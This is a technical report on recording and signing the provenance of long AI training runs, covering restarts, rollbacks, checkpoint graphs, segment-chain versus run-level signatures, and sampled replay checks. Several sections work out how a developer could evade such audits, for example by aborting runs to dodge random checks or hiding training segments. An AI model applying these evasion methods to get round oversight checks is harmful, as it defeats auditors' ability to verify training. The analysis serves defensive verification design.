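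A developer can account for replica failures by writing the scheduler's behavior into the recipe. The recipe might state that if a replica fails, the others continue and the learning rate falls by a set formula. The run then passes verification no matter which machines fail, though a verifier would still need a log of batch sizes to know what happened. A system like ElasWave, which keeps the batch size constant, needs no such rule.

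Suppose an engineer lowers the learning rate by hand at step 300,000. SLSA's threats include a project owner who uses remote debugging access to alter a build in progress. At Level 3, the record must list the owner's actions as external parameters, and verification fails because they don't match the expected ones. An engineer's honest change would fail verification in the same way. The developer could publish new expectations, though SLSA suggests that changing them might require two people. The developer could also end the build at step 300,000 and start another with the new setting.

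Rollbacks are the most awkward case. Say the loss spikes at step 50,000, and engineers return to the checkpoint from step 49,000 and skip the next 200 batches. The released weights descend from that checkpoint without a gap. But the 1,000 abandoned steps also influenced the model, because the engineers used them to decide what to skip. If the dependency list names only whole data files, it won't show the skipped batches, and a verifier may wrongly conclude that the model trained on every example. An automatic rule for handling spikes could be part of the recipe. If the engineers chose the batches by eye, their choice is an external parameter and belongs in the record.

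A workable definition would combine succession with a looser version of the recipe test. It would count a run as one build if its training state is unbroken and every change of settings either follows a rule declared beforehand or appears in the record. The number of job IDs would then matter very little.

### Two ways to fit the standard

SLSA allows two defences against a poisoned cache. Either every entry has its own Level 3 provenance, or only the control plane, the part of the platform that starts builds and writes their records, can add entries. Applied to checkpoints, the first defence amounts to treating each segment of the run as a separate build. The second fits a single build for the whole job, with the platform handling restarts internally.

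If each segment is a build, its output is the checkpoint it saves, and the next segment lists that checkpoint as a dependency. The hypothetical 2,048-chip job, with about 45 interruptions, would produce about 46 records. Each record has its own parameters, so it can easily include a new driver or learning rate. Recovery inside a running job is still a problem because the new segment may not get a fresh environment.

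The verifier must trust the builder of every segment and follow the dependencies back to the start of the run. SLSA makes checking dependencies optional, and an artifact's level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. A model could therefore have Level 3 provenance for a final segment of two days and no provenance for the previous 75 days. SLSA also defines a verification summary, in which a trusted party checks the records and signs the result. Users would then not have to check 46 records themselves, but they would have to trust that party.

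If the whole job is one build, users get one record, and the restarts need not appear in it. The verifier then has to trust a much larger platform, including the scheduler, the recovery software and the checkpoint storage, as well as everyone who could alter them over eleven weeks. SLSA makes a similar point about GitHub, where developers can reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, but users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow. On a training cluster, they would have to trust the people who maintain the recovery software. SLSA recommends that the builder's identifier lead to documentation of what the identifier covers, which would be the natural place to explain how the platform handles restarts.

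Keeping restarts internal to one build is difficult in practice because the developer's own training program usually writes and loads the checkpoints, and SLSA classes the developer as an untrusted user of the platform. To make restarts internal, the platform would have to hash each checkpoint, protect it from changes and choose which one to load. In a laboratory that owns its cluster, this separation between developer and platform could be mostly nominal.

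A compromise would be to let a build continue through crashes but start a new one whenever a person changes something. ByteDance's three-month job, which engineers stopped 20 times to change code or data, would then count as 21 builds, or more if they also installed changes while recovering from crashes.

### What the standards groups have said

Neither SLSA nor its parent body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), appears to have taken a position on whether a resumed training run is one build or several. Google (2023) proposed thinking of training as a build. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, generates provenance for a model trained on CIFAR10, a small image dataset. It leaves accelerators and training that takes several hours to future work. Google Cloud names the length and cost of training as a challenge in adapting SLSA to AI.

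CoSAI comes closest to a rule. It tells producers to sign every model artifact as early as possible, including those made by altering earlier ones, and it places chained signatures at the second of three maturity levels. The literal wording could cover every checkpoint, but it probably wasn't written with crash recovery in mind, since its examples are fine-tuning, distillation and similar ways of making one model from another.

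OpenSSF has concentrated on signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for signing and verifying models of any size. OpenSSF plans to add details such as training data sources and the hardware used, which would at least give developers somewhere to list replacement machines. In version 2, OpenSSF aims to bring multiple security claims together, according to its *Signing the Future* (2026).

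SLSA's *Current activities* lists the Build Environment track and another on dependencies, but nothing specific to training. The Build Environment draft could still settle indirectly whether a restarted run counts as one build, because it gives each "specific execution" of a build its own permanent ID. However, it doesn't specify whether a resumed job is a new execution, which would need a new ID after every restart, or a continuation, in which case one ID could cover all eleven weeks.

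## How can restarts, rollbacks and branches be recorded as a graph of checkpoints?

A training run can be recorded as a graph whose nodes are training states and whose edges are the segments of training that turned one state into another. The graph shows which segments led to the released model, which a chronological list of restarts can't do. After a rollback, for example, two stretches of training start from the same checkpoint, and usually only one of them leads to the final weights. Programmers already track source code this way in Git, where every saved version records the version or versions it came from.

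*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes two systems that apply the idea to models. HvCoSS++ stores datasets, scripts, settings and trained weights in one graph and names each item by its digest. GovernAI records models' ancestry and branches in an append-only ledger. The same structure can also record the states within a single run.

### What the nodes and edges record

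Each node in the graph is a training state, identified by the digest of its checkpoint. A step number is not enough to identify a state, because a run that rolls back can reach step 70,000 twice with different weights.

The record for an edge needs these fields:

- the digests of the starting and ending states
- the code version and software image
- the configuration, including anything an engineer changed by hand
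- the range of data that the segment read
- the machines it ran on
- when it started and finished, and why it stopped

The list of training claims from Tan and colleagues covers most of these fields. It includes digests of a run's outputs but not of the checkpoint the run started from. Without that digest, nothing links a run's record to the record of the run that produced its starting checkpoint.

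A job may save many checkpoints during a segment before it is interrupted, and engineers may later return to any of them. The record therefore splits the segment into one edge for each stretch between checkpoints. Since nobody knows which checkpoint engineers will return to, the job has to record each checkpoint's digest when it saves the checkpoint.

A graph can keep a checkpoint's digest after the file is deleted. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford and publishes its training history, kept a permanent checkpoint every 20,000 steps when it trained its 8B model (eight billion weights) and deleted the more frequent temporary ones. A graph of that run could include a node for each deleted checkpoint, but nobody could check the digest by hashing the file again.

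A range of steps identifies the data only if a verifier can work out the order in which the job read it. In its later 32B run, Marin at first shuffled each dataset with a formula that puts item (a·x + b) mod N at position *x*, where N is the number of items and *a* shares no factor with N. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 1, the order is 1, 4, 7, 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8. A verifier who knows *a*, *b*, N and the range of positions can identify every item that a segment read from that dataset.

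If the order in which a job reads its data depends on which machines failed, the job has to log what it read. In *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) describe a system that logs events for individual examples, hashes the logs into a Merkle tree and publishes only the root. The root stays the same size, while the private log grows with every event. They tested the system on much smaller jobs than language-model pretraining.

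### The rules a verifier checks

1. Every state except the initial one has a recorded producer, meaning a segment or other operation that ended in it.
2. Each segment started from the state it names. The digest that the job measured on loading must match the node's digest.
3. The graph has no cycles.
4. A path leads from the initial state to the released model.

Requiring every checkpoint except the initial state to have a producer rules out checkpoints of unexplained origin, such as one copied from another company. But a developer could still declare an already trained model to be the initial state. For a run that starts from scratch, the record should include the program and random seed that generated the first weights, so that a verifier can regenerate them.

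A rollback doesn't create a cycle, because the run resumes from an existing node and adds a new edge from it. A cycle would mean that two states each descend from the other, which can only happen in a mistaken or forged record. Developers can prevent cycles by including in each record the hash of the record before it. Creating a cycle would then require a record containing a hash that depends on that same record.

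The last edge on the path to the released model usually represents a conversion program that drops the optimizer state and rounds the weights, without any training. This edge also needs a record, or the graph won't show what produced the released file.

Like the succession test, these rules don't cover what happened inside a segment, but a few quick checks catch careless forgeries. The step numbers should be consistent, no segment should start before the checkpoint it loads exists, and no machine should appear in two segments at the same time.

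Crashes are unplanned, so a verifier can't check the graph against a plan drawn up before training. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that some existing provenance systems need such a plan, since they can attest only to tasks specified in full before they ran. *SciCheck*'s proposed system commits to a checkpoint after every epoch, or full pass through the data. This would be too infrequent for a language model. Marin's 32B run needed 160,000 steps to complete one epoch of its main dataset.

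### A run of 100,000 steps

Suppose a run uses 1,024 devices, each processing one training sequence per step, and saves a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. It crashes at step 43,000 and resumes from step 40,000 on replacement machines. Soon after step 60,000 the loss starts to rise, and by step 70,000 it hasn't recovered. The engineers go back to step 60,000 and skip the next million sequences. By then another job has taken 256 of the devices, so the run continues on 768 until step 100,000.

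In the table, S40 is the state at step 40,000, and so on. Checkpoints where nothing changed are left out.

| Edge | From | To | Steps | Sequences (millions) | Devices | Led to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | S0 | S40 | 1–40,000 | 0–40.96 | 1,024 | Yes |
| B | S40 | None (crash) | 40,001–43,000 | 40.96–44.03 | 1,024 | No |
| C | S40 | S60 | 40,001–60,000 | 40.96–61.44 | 1,024, some replaced | Yes |
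| D | S60 | S70 | 60,001–70,000 | 61.44–71.68 | Same as C | No |
| E | S60 | S100 | 60,001–100,000 | 62.44–93.16 | 768 | Yes |

Written out, the record for edge E might read:

- Starting and ending states: the digests of S60 and S100
- Code: the same commit and software image as edge D
- Configuration: the same file, with 768 sequences per step instead of 1,024 and a new starting position in the data
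- Data: sequences from 62.44 million to 93.16 million, in the declared order
- Machines: the serial numbers of 96 servers with eight devices each
- Times: 9 May, 08:10, to 18 May, 14:23; the run was complete

A verifier finds the path that made the model by starting at S100 and working backward. Edge E leads to S60, edge C to S40, and edge A to S0. Edges B and D are not on this path, so their work was discarded.

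The cluster computed 40,000 + 3,000 + 20,000 + 10,000 + 40,000 = 113,000 steps, of which 100,000 contributed to the model and 13,000, or 11.5%, were discarded. But a step on 768 devices processes fewer sequences than a step on 1,024, so anyone estimating the run's total computation should count sequences instead. The cluster processed 105.5 million sequences, of which 92.2 million contributed to the model, so the discarded share was 12.6%.

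Most of that loss comes from the rollback. For comparison, Lockwood infers in *MAI-1* that pretraining Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 model took 510 hours. Repeating steps after returning to a checkpoint took 6.5 hours, or about 1.3% of that time.

Edge B has no ending digest because the crash destroyed the state. The figure of 43,000 comes from the job's own logs, which are weaker evidence than a digest that someone can check against a file.

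Edge E is the hardest to record correctly. It continues from S60 with one value of the training state changed, the position in the data. The developer could give the edited state its own node, but it is simpler to list the change in E's configuration, as above. A verifier can then check that the job loaded S60 and started reading at sequence 62.44 million. The job also has to divide S60 among fewer devices, so this check needs a digest that stays the same when the layout changes.

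The cluster trained on the million skipped sequences during edge D, but the released model's weights don't depend on them. They therefore belong in a list of data for the whole job but not in a list for the released model.

### Why discarded branches should stay in the record

If the developer deleted the records of edges B and D, the remaining graph would still pass all four rules. One way to expose such an omission is to number the segments and publish one entry when a segment starts and another when it ends. Edge B's first entry would then exist before the crash, and a reader would notice a missing number.

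The records of B and D show why data was skipped and account for several days of computing that would otherwise look like idle time or undeclared training.

Discarded branches matter even more when the developer compares branches to decide which one to release. Suppose a laboratory trains ten branches from the same checkpoint and releases the one that scores best on a safety test. If the record covers only the released branch, its score looks like the result of a single attempt.

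The record is also hard to fill in later. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that nobody can reconstruct a training run's provenance afterwards, because training is non-deterministic. With ordinary software, someone could in principle regenerate the build logs by building it again. The claim about training is slightly too strong, since some systems can repeat steps exactly, but they still need the old checkpoint, the same data and suitable machines.

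The record of a discarded branch takes very little storage compared with the checkpoint. The developer can delete S70 and keep its digest, but nobody could then check whether the digest was right.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a pipeline in which every stage writes a manifest next to its output and a copy to a central registry. The central copy preserves the record of a discarded branch if an engineer deletes a checkpoint's folder, including the manifest inside it, to free space.

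### Nodes with several parents

Developers sometimes average the weights of several checkpoints, hoping to get a better model than any one of them. If the released model is the average of S80, S90 and S100, a weight with the values 0.30, 0.36 and 0.33 becomes 0.33. The new node has three parents, and its record must include their digests, their shares in the average and the numerical precision. Averaging takes far less compute than training, so a verifier who has the three checkpoints can repeat it and compare digests.

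Those three checkpoints lie on the same branch, so the count of contributing steps stays at 100,000. If the engineers instead average S100 with S70, the walk backward reaches edge D through S70. Then 110,000 of the 113,000 steps contributed, although no checkpoint has a step number above 100,000. A verifier should therefore recompute which edges are discarded for each released model instead of relying on a label in the record.

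A running average of the weights needs no extra parents in the graph, because it has a single history. Marin kept one for evaluation in its 32B run, with a factor of 0.995. After each step, the averaged weight *e* becomes 0.995·*e* + 0.005·*w*, where *w* is the current weight, so the last few hundred steps have most of the influence. If the job is to continue the average after a break, the checkpoint and its digest must include it.

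Two edges can also meet at one node without any averaging. If engineers rerun steps 40,001 to 50,000 and reproduce the result bit for bit, the original run and the rerun are both edges from S40 to S50. Either edge alone is enough to account for S50, and their agreement is evidence that the record is right.

One model can also influence another through text. Microsoft AI (2026) made its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, by first training three specialists from one base model: one for science and competitive programming, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a consolidated model on the reasoning the specialists had written. A graph that tracked only weights could show the specialists as three abandoned branches.

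Microsoft AI used the same method to rescue failed runs. Returning to a checkpoint from before a collapse often didn't help, because the instability had entered the weights many steps earlier. Engineers instead trained a base checkpoint on text that the failed run had produced, and about a million reasoning traces were enough to match the old model's performance. Because the failed run contributes data rather than weights to the new model, the graph needs a node for each generated dataset, linked to the model that produced it, and tracing a model's history must follow data as well as weights.

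### Atlas, C2PA and AIBoMGen

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a design that comes close to this graph. A client program hashes every artifact that enters or leaves a pipeline. When an operation finishes, the client signs these hashes and information about the hardware and software with a key that the TEE generated. The paper calls the signed record a transformation attestation.

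Each attestation also includes the hash of the attestation for every input that passed verification. Edge E's attestation would contain the digest of S60 and the hash of edge C's attestation, which would contain the hash of edge A's. Altering A's attestation would break the link from C's.

Atlas stores attestations in an append-only log built as a Merkle tree. It can also give each pipeline, or each round of retraining, its own tree and chain the trees together. In simplified form, the new root is R₂ = H(N₂, R₁), where H is the hash function, N₂ is the root for the new entries and R₁ is the earlier tree's root. R₂ therefore commits to both sets of records, and a verifier can check records across both with less searching.

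Atlas's training overhead stayed under 8% in every test, though Spoczynski and colleagues call the tests preliminary. The tests were small, covering the fine-tuning of BERT (an older language model) and of a model that ranks search results. Spoczynski and colleagues left coordinating several TEEs across training nodes and tracking the provenance of combined models for future work. Atlas is therefore untested on a run with 1,024 devices, like the example, and on averaged checkpoints, which are combined models.

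The client signs an attestation when an operation concludes, so edge B, which crashed before concluding, has none. If edges A and B were one operation, S40 would have no attestation either, and the resumed run would start from a state without a producer. To avoid this, a training job would have to treat every save as the end of an operation.

C2PA is a standard for tracing the origin and editing of photographs, video and other media. Each file, called an asset, has a signed manifest that can list its ingredients. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends making each incremental checkpoint an asset whose ingredients are the previous checkpoint and the training dataset. S100's manifest would list S90, S90's would list S80, and so on back to the start.

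This works well for the path that made the model, but edge B produced no file, so it has no manifest to appear in. S70 could have a manifest, but nothing on the path to the released model would refer to it. The guidance also accepts a record of the final model alone if the developer has no intermediate checkpoints or doesn't plan to release a version based on one. A run that keeps checkpoints only for crash recovery seems to qualify, so a developer could follow the guidance without recording any breaks. C2PA has no guidance yet on ensembles, in which several models produce an output together. An averaged checkpoint looks easier to record, since its manifest could list several models as ingredients.

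*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) records the whole training job as a single unit. Its platform runs a fixed training program, hashes the inputs and outputs after training, and signs an in-toto record and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a structured list of what went into the model. Because users can't run their own code, the platform can attest to the process without a trusted execution environment (TEE), provided that readers trust the platform's operator.

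Producing the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds whether a job ran for 5 epochs or 100. The longest of these jobs lasted under four minutes, so the figure is weak evidence of how long it would take to hash a checkpoint of several hundred gigabytes. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking AIBOMs into a full lineage chain to future work. Until then, someone could submit each segment as a separate job, with the last checkpoint as its base model, and match the digests by hand. A job that crashed would probably leave no AIBOM, because the hashing comes after training.

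### Redrawing Marin's 32B run

Few developers publish enough detail to build a checkpoint graph of a real run. Marin's retrospective on its 32B model does give step numbers for most of the major changes. The run branched at two checkpoints, steps 80,000 and 160,000.

| Steps | What changed | Led to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–80,000 | Original design; hardware changed at 18,500 and 21,010 | Yes |
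| 80,000–about 82,000 | Rebuilt optimizer state; a different optimizer | No |
| 80,000–160,000 | Added a normalization step to the attention layers | Yes |
| 160,000–192,000 ("Bison") | Lower learning rate, more high-quality data | No |
| 160,000–192,000 ("Mantis") | Cleaner math data, better shuffling | Yes |

The project computed at least 224,000 steps, and the released model descends from 192,000 of them, so at least 14% were discarded. The true share is a little higher because this count leaves out the short restarts at step 80,000 and any steps the job repeated after preemptions.

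In this case, recording the discarded branch helps the developer. Bison had trained on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because an old copy of a dataset was still in a cache. Anyone who saw only a list of the project's data might suspect that the released model had trained on the answers. The graph shows that Mantis started from step 160,000, before Bison trained on the contaminated data.

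Marin's hardware changes resemble the one in the 100,000-step example. Marin started on four groups of TPUs, dropped to three, and then moved to an older type of TPU. With three groups, the batch shrank from 8,192 sequences to 7,680, because 8,192 isn't divisible by three.

Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that anyone can retrace or reproduce the training. The phases can be retraced, but some details are inconsistent. Marin's *Tootsie 32B*, a note from early in the run, puts the smaller batch at the equivalent of 6,144 sequences, not 7,680. One of these figures could be a mistake, or the batch size may have changed twice. The retrospective also gives the discarded restarts about 0.02 trillion tokens, which is only some 600 steps at that batch size, but its table lists about 2,000 steps. It marks both the token and step counts as approximate.

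The retrospective mentions that the segment after the break at step 80,000 loaded the old weights, and Marin's note on fixing the loss spikes adds that the engineers kept the optimizer state too. Normalization also added weights that no earlier segment had trained. A proper graph would need a separate edge for this conversion, with a digest of the resulting state.

For the earlier 8B model, Marin describes "a single linear run" with side paths. But in one sentence of an informal note, Marin's *Tootsie 8B phoenix cooldown ("starling")*, an engineer mentions that the final run started from a slightly earlier checkpoint after a mistake spoiled the previous attempt. This restart created a fork with a discarded branch.

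Marin's software treats an experiment as a graph of steps, but a whole training job is a single step, however often it stops. Marin's *Executor framework* says that output paths include a hash of the settings and dependencies, and that a job which resumes in another region can write its later checkpoints in that region. A path is therefore a poor way to identify a training state.

The newer system described in Marin's *Lazy artifacts* identifies outputs by name and version, with no hash in the path. If someone changes the settings behind an existing name, the software logs a warning and supplies the old result. Its fingerprint of the settings leaves out the hardware, so that switching to other TPUs doesn't make a checkpoint count as different. This is convenient for researchers, but a verifier would want the hardware recorded on every edge. Researchers can also adopt a checkpoint from a separate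 run, and the software then records where the file came from. In a checkpoint graph, the adopted checkpoint would be a node with a location but no producer until someone added the record of the run that made it.

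## Should each segment be signed, or the whole run once?

A checkpoint graph is an ordinary file that anyone with access can edit until someone signs it. The signer can sign each segment's record as soon as the segment ends, or sign one statement for the whole run after it finishes. Both methods can record nearly the same facts, so the main difference is how long those facts stay editable.

### The two forms written out

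In a chain, the signer issues one statement per segment:

Sᵢ = Sign(startᵢ, endᵢ, recipeᵢ, H(Sᵢ₋₁))

Here S is a signed statement, not a training state. Its first two fields are the digests of the states that the segment loaded and saved. The recipe covers the segment's code, settings and data. The last field, H(Sᵢ₋₁), is the digest of the previous statement and is empty in the first statement.

A run-level statement has one signature, made at the end:

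R = Sign(initial state, released model, recipe, list of breaks)

The barest version of a run-level statement leaves out the list of breaks. The fullest gives the digests saved and loaded at every break, so it contains about as much as a chain of signed segments. But in the invented 2,048-chip job, the record of week three would be signed that week with a chain, while a run-level signer would leave it unsigned for another eight weeks.

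After a rollback, "previous statement" can mean either the statement for the edge that saved the restored state or the last statement issued. In the 100,000-step example, edge E continues from the state that edge C saved, although edge D ran just before it. If E's statement links only to C's, the developer can delete D's statement and the chain still verifies. Linking E's statement to D's as well adds 32 bytes and makes the deletion detectable.

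### Five manipulations

| Manipulation | Chain | Run-level statement |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the state at a break | Digests don't match | No trace, unless the statement lists both digests at each break |
| Inserting an unreported segment | Digests don't match, unless the signer cooperates | The same |
| Omitting a segment | Visible if the model descends from it; otherwise needs a second link, log or counter | Depends on the signer's honesty |
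| Cutting off the end | Visible if the model comes from the missing part; otherwise needs a log | Only the signer can do it |
| Keeping two competing continuations | Needs a log or counter | Needs a log |

Suppose a storage attacker replaces the checkpoint between segments 12 and 13. If each segment is signed, the job hashes the file before loading it, finds that the digest differs from the one in S₁₂, and stops. With a bare run-level statement, the initial and final digests are both correct and nothing shows the swap. A full list of breaks would show it, but the list is an unsigned file that the attacker may be able to edit to hide the swap. Even if the attacker can't, a verifier who first reads the list on the last day learns of the swap after weeks of training on the wrong state.

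Digest matching can't detect a stale-state attack, though. Segment 13 would look like an ordinary rollback unless a log or counter showed which state was the latest.

Suppose someone trains for 500 extra steps on undeclared data between the same two segments. If an outsider does this, the checkpoint changes and the digests disagree, as before. A dishonest signer can make the digests match by waiting until after the extra steps to sign S₁₂ and giving the later state as the segment's end. Requiring statements to reach a public log within minutes of each save would leave less time for this, but wouldn't prevent it.

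Omitting a segment that led to the model breaks the chain, because S₂₁ contains the digest of S₂₀. To hide S₂₀, the signer would have to reissue all 26 later statements, and any logged copies of the originals would contradict the new versions. Spoczynski and colleagues require that Atlas's verifiers be able to detect stages that a pipeline skips or runs out of order. The verifiers compare the record with what they expected, which works for stages such as data preparation, training and evaluation but not for unplanned breaks.

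The first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a developer can leave out the last segments. If it shows only 40 of 46 statements but releases the final model, the model's digest won't match the one in the last statement shown. But the developer could release the model from segment 40 and secretly train the later segments for its own use, perhaps to keep its reported computation below a legal threshold. The 40 statements would still be valid and would match the released model. A closing statement that declares the run finished helps against outsiders who cut the chain short, because they can't forge one. A single statement covering the whole run gives the same protection. Neither prevents the signer from declaring the end too early, though later log entries could reveal it.

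Two signed segments, S₁₃ and S₁₃′, can both name S₁₂ as their predecessor. Branching is normal in training, but it becomes a problem if the developer shows one branch to a regulator and another to customers, because each branch verifies on its own. A log reveals both branches if the developer submitted both, and a hardware counter that never allows the number 13 twice could prevent the second signature. Signing the whole run once has the same problem, because the developer could sign two run-level statements with the same initial state.

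A chain of signed segments is clearly better than a single run-level statement against an attacker who tampers with storage. Both depend on a log to guard against a dishonest signer, but a chain puts more commitments in the log that the signer can later be held to.

### Keys, cost, secrecy and losing the signer

A chain needs a working key at every break for 77 days, because a job that crashes overnight can't wait for someone to retrieve the key from a safe. A run-level key can stay offline until the last day. This advantage is limited, because an intruder who can't reach the key may still be able to edit the records it will sign. But the chain's key is still more exposed, and a thief who steals it in week five can sign false statements from then on and re-sign the first five weeks unless a log already holds the originals.

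A computer can check 46 signatures in well under a second, but comparing 46 recipes with what the verifier expected takes longer. Hashing every saved checkpoint as well means reading about 39 terabytes, which takes one processor core more than five hours at 2 gigabytes a second, and is possible only if the developer kept every checkpoint. For a run-level statement, the verifier hashes the 140-gigabyte release, which takes little more than a minute at the same speed.

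A chain of segment statements reveals more than a single run-level statement, including when machines failed, how many chips the developer had and how often engineers changed the learning rate. To keep these details confidential, the developer can publish only the statements' digests and show the contents to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. A run-level statement leaves the details out, which hides them from the verifier as well as the public.

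If the cloud provider that signs the records goes out of business in week six, the earlier statements in a chain of segment statements stay valid, and a new signer can begin by naming the last one. SLSA requires consumers to accept only specific pairs of signer and builder, so verifiers would also have to approve the new pair. With a single statement for the whole run, the new signer would have to vouch for six weeks of training that it never observed.

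### A signed record for every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a chain in which each segment is one training step. The chain is meant to let readers check which data trained a model without repeating the training.

The record, which they call a tape, starts with a root record. It contains a nonce (a random number for one-time use), the protocol settings, digests of the initial state and of the program for one training step, and the first public key. A long-lived key signs it. A second record measures the recording software itself. The recorder then does the following at every step:

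1. It commits to the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data before the step.
2. The step runs, and the recorder commits to the new weights and optimizer state.
3. It hashes these commitments with the nonce and the previous record to get a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it replays the step from a saved copy of the state and compares the results.
4. It signs the record, derives the next key by hashing the current one, and never uses the current one again.

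The trainer learns whether a step will be checked only after committing to its result, so it can't choose to cheat only on unchecked steps. With one-use keys, a stolen key does less damage than it would in an ordinary chain. Hashing works in one direction, so a thief who takes Tuesday's key can't work out Monday's and rewrite Monday's records.

A commitment here takes less computation than a full digest. At 12 bytes per weight, a full digest of a model with two billion weights would require hashing 24 gigabytes before and after every step. Instead, the recorder multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the small product, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. Some changes to the weights leave the sketch the same. However, Liu and Sharma prove that if the narrow matrix has *l* columns, any such change must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in a single row of the weight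 matrix, so nobody can hide an edit to just one or two. They also trained a model with 100 million weights to evade the sketch while changing its behavior on chosen texts. The sketch detected every attempt shown in their plots.

The tape also includes short hashes of every run of consecutive tokens in the training data. A reader can use these to test whether a particular passage was in the data, or to show that it wasn't. This helps find leaked test questions, but it also lets anyone who guesses a confidential passage confirm the guess.

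With 1% of steps replayed, a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 19% longer to train and used at most 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would add about 15 days to the 77-day job. This estimate is rough because the measurements come from two GPUs.

The main weakness is that the recorder runs on the trainer's own machines. Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes a cryptographic proof that the recorder ran correctly. For speed, their working system replaces that proof with an obfuscated program, which is scrambled so that its owner can't easily read it, alter it or extract its secrets. They call this an engineering assumption and don't claim that the program is exhaustively secure. They had no full professional audit, but they gave Kimi K3, an AI model working as a coding agent, eight hours to forge a tape, and it failed. This is thin evidence, because a laboratory with a reason to cheat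 could spend months trying and use stronger models. Anyone who extracted the secrets could sign a false tape from the root record onward, despite the one-use keys.

Interruptions are the other difficulty, because the protocol allows one attempt per nonce and rejects any run that aborts. If one step crashes, the software blocks all further training in that session. The verifier's server can save its progress when a connection drops, but the appendices describe no way for the training job to resume. The hypothetical 2,048-chip job would have about 45 interruptions on average. If they occur independently, the chance of finishing without one is e⁻⁴⁵, or about 3 in 10²⁰.

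A developer could start a new tape from the last checkpoint, much as the system already lets fine-tuning start from an existing model. Someone would then have to join the tapes. The weights are easy to match because a verifier can recompute their sketch. The optimizer state is harder to match because the recorder discards the secret random multipliers used in its commitment, so the job would probably need to store an ordinary digest of the optimizer state with every checkpoint.

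### Why free restarts weaken sampled checks

Allowing unlimited restarts would undo much of the protection from random checks, although rejecting every aborted run seems harsh. Suppose a developer trains 300 steps on undeclared data. Each step has a 99% chance of escaping a check, so all 300 escape with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the developer can abort whenever a check lands on an altered step and retry with a new nonce, they will succeed after an average of 1/0.049, or about 20 attempts.

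Liu and Sharma put the figure at 100 attempts, which they get by dividing 1 by the check rate of 0.01. But that division gives the average number of steps from one check to the next. The number of attempts depends on how many steps the developer altered. For *k* altered steps it is (1/0.99)ᵏ:

| Altered steps | Chance that one attempt passes | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
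| 300 | 4.9% | 20 |
| 458 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 |

The estimate of 100 is right if a developer needs to alter about 458 steps, but it is far too high if they need to alter only 100 steps and far too low if they need to alter 1,000.

The table assumes that a replay always exposes an altered step. This is reasonable for undeclared data, because such data changes the optimizer state as well as the weights, and the replay compares the whole optimizer state. Liu and Sharma prove a much weaker guarantee for the worst case, in which someone edits only the weights and leaves the sketch unchanged. The replay can then detect the edit only by comparing one randomly chosen weight. For an edit to 1,000 weights out of two billion, the chance of discovery would be 1 in 2 million, even on a step that the recorder checks. Only the experiments support the claim that such edits achieve nothing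 useful.

A developer might be able to afford twenty attempts at one segment, but not at a whole run. The next table uses the 77-day job with 46 segments of about 1.7 days each, assuming that the developer always finishes an attempt before discarding it.

| What the developer repeats | Expected attempts | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 20 runs | About four years |
| One segment containing all 300 altered steps | 20 segments | 32 days |
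| Any of 46 segments, with the altered steps spread evenly | 49 segments in total | 5 days |
| Each altered step by itself | 303 steps in total | 3 steps |

In the third row, each segment has six or seven altered steps and about a 94% chance of passing the first time, so only about three of the 46 segments need repeating. A developer who aborts as soon as a check finds an altered step would lose even less time. In the last row, the developer loses almost no time to the checks. If the developer can restart freely, frequent checkpoints therefore reduce the time lost by cheating.

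The aborted attempts would look like crashes. In a job that expects 45 real ones, three more would hardly stand out.

### Counting the attempts

One remedy is to log every attempt. The start and end entries that expose deleted branches can also record attempts, if each start entry includes the nonce and a restarted job refers to the failed attempt. The log or the verifier should supply the nonce. In Liu and Sharma's working system, the obfuscated recorder generates it, so a trainer who never connected to the verifier could make practice attempts without anyone else knowing.

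With a complete log, a verifier can look for crashes that coincide with checks. Hardware faults are independent of the random draw, so about 1% of them should interrupt a step that the recorder has selected for replay. An honest run with 45 genuine crashes would average 0.45 such interruptions, and only about 1% of such runs would have three or more. The developer in the third row of the table would produce about three. A count that high would justify questioning the developer but would not be proof, and the test works only if the job sends out each draw before it can abort.

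A better remedy is to reveal which steps will be checked only after the trainer has committed to all of them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that the auditor choose a secret random seed and publish a commitment to it before training. The trainer publishes a commitment to every step and links these commitments in a hash chain. The auditor signs the end of the chain so that it can't be changed, and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps to check. The trainer gains nothing by aborting halfway, because it doesn't know during training which steps will be checked.

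In a variant for long runs, the auditor does this separately for each window of steps, with a new seed each time. If the trainer aborts after the seed is public, or can't produce the data for a selected step, the auditor rejects the window without drawing again. Crashes before the freeze seem manageable because the design requires training to be exactly repeatable, so if the job resumes in the same layout, the repeated steps should produce the same commitments.

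Because the draw comes late, the trainer must store whatever it may need to answer a check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that saving the weights of a 405-billion-weight model at each of 100 steps takes 81 terabytes. For longer windows, the trainer could keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them.

The strict rule could also penalize honest trainers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors in a run of that size, and a step with such an error won't match its replay. If each error affected a different step in a run of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 steps would include one to ten affected steps on average. The researchers list telling these errors from tampering as an open problem.

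### One summary over a checked chain

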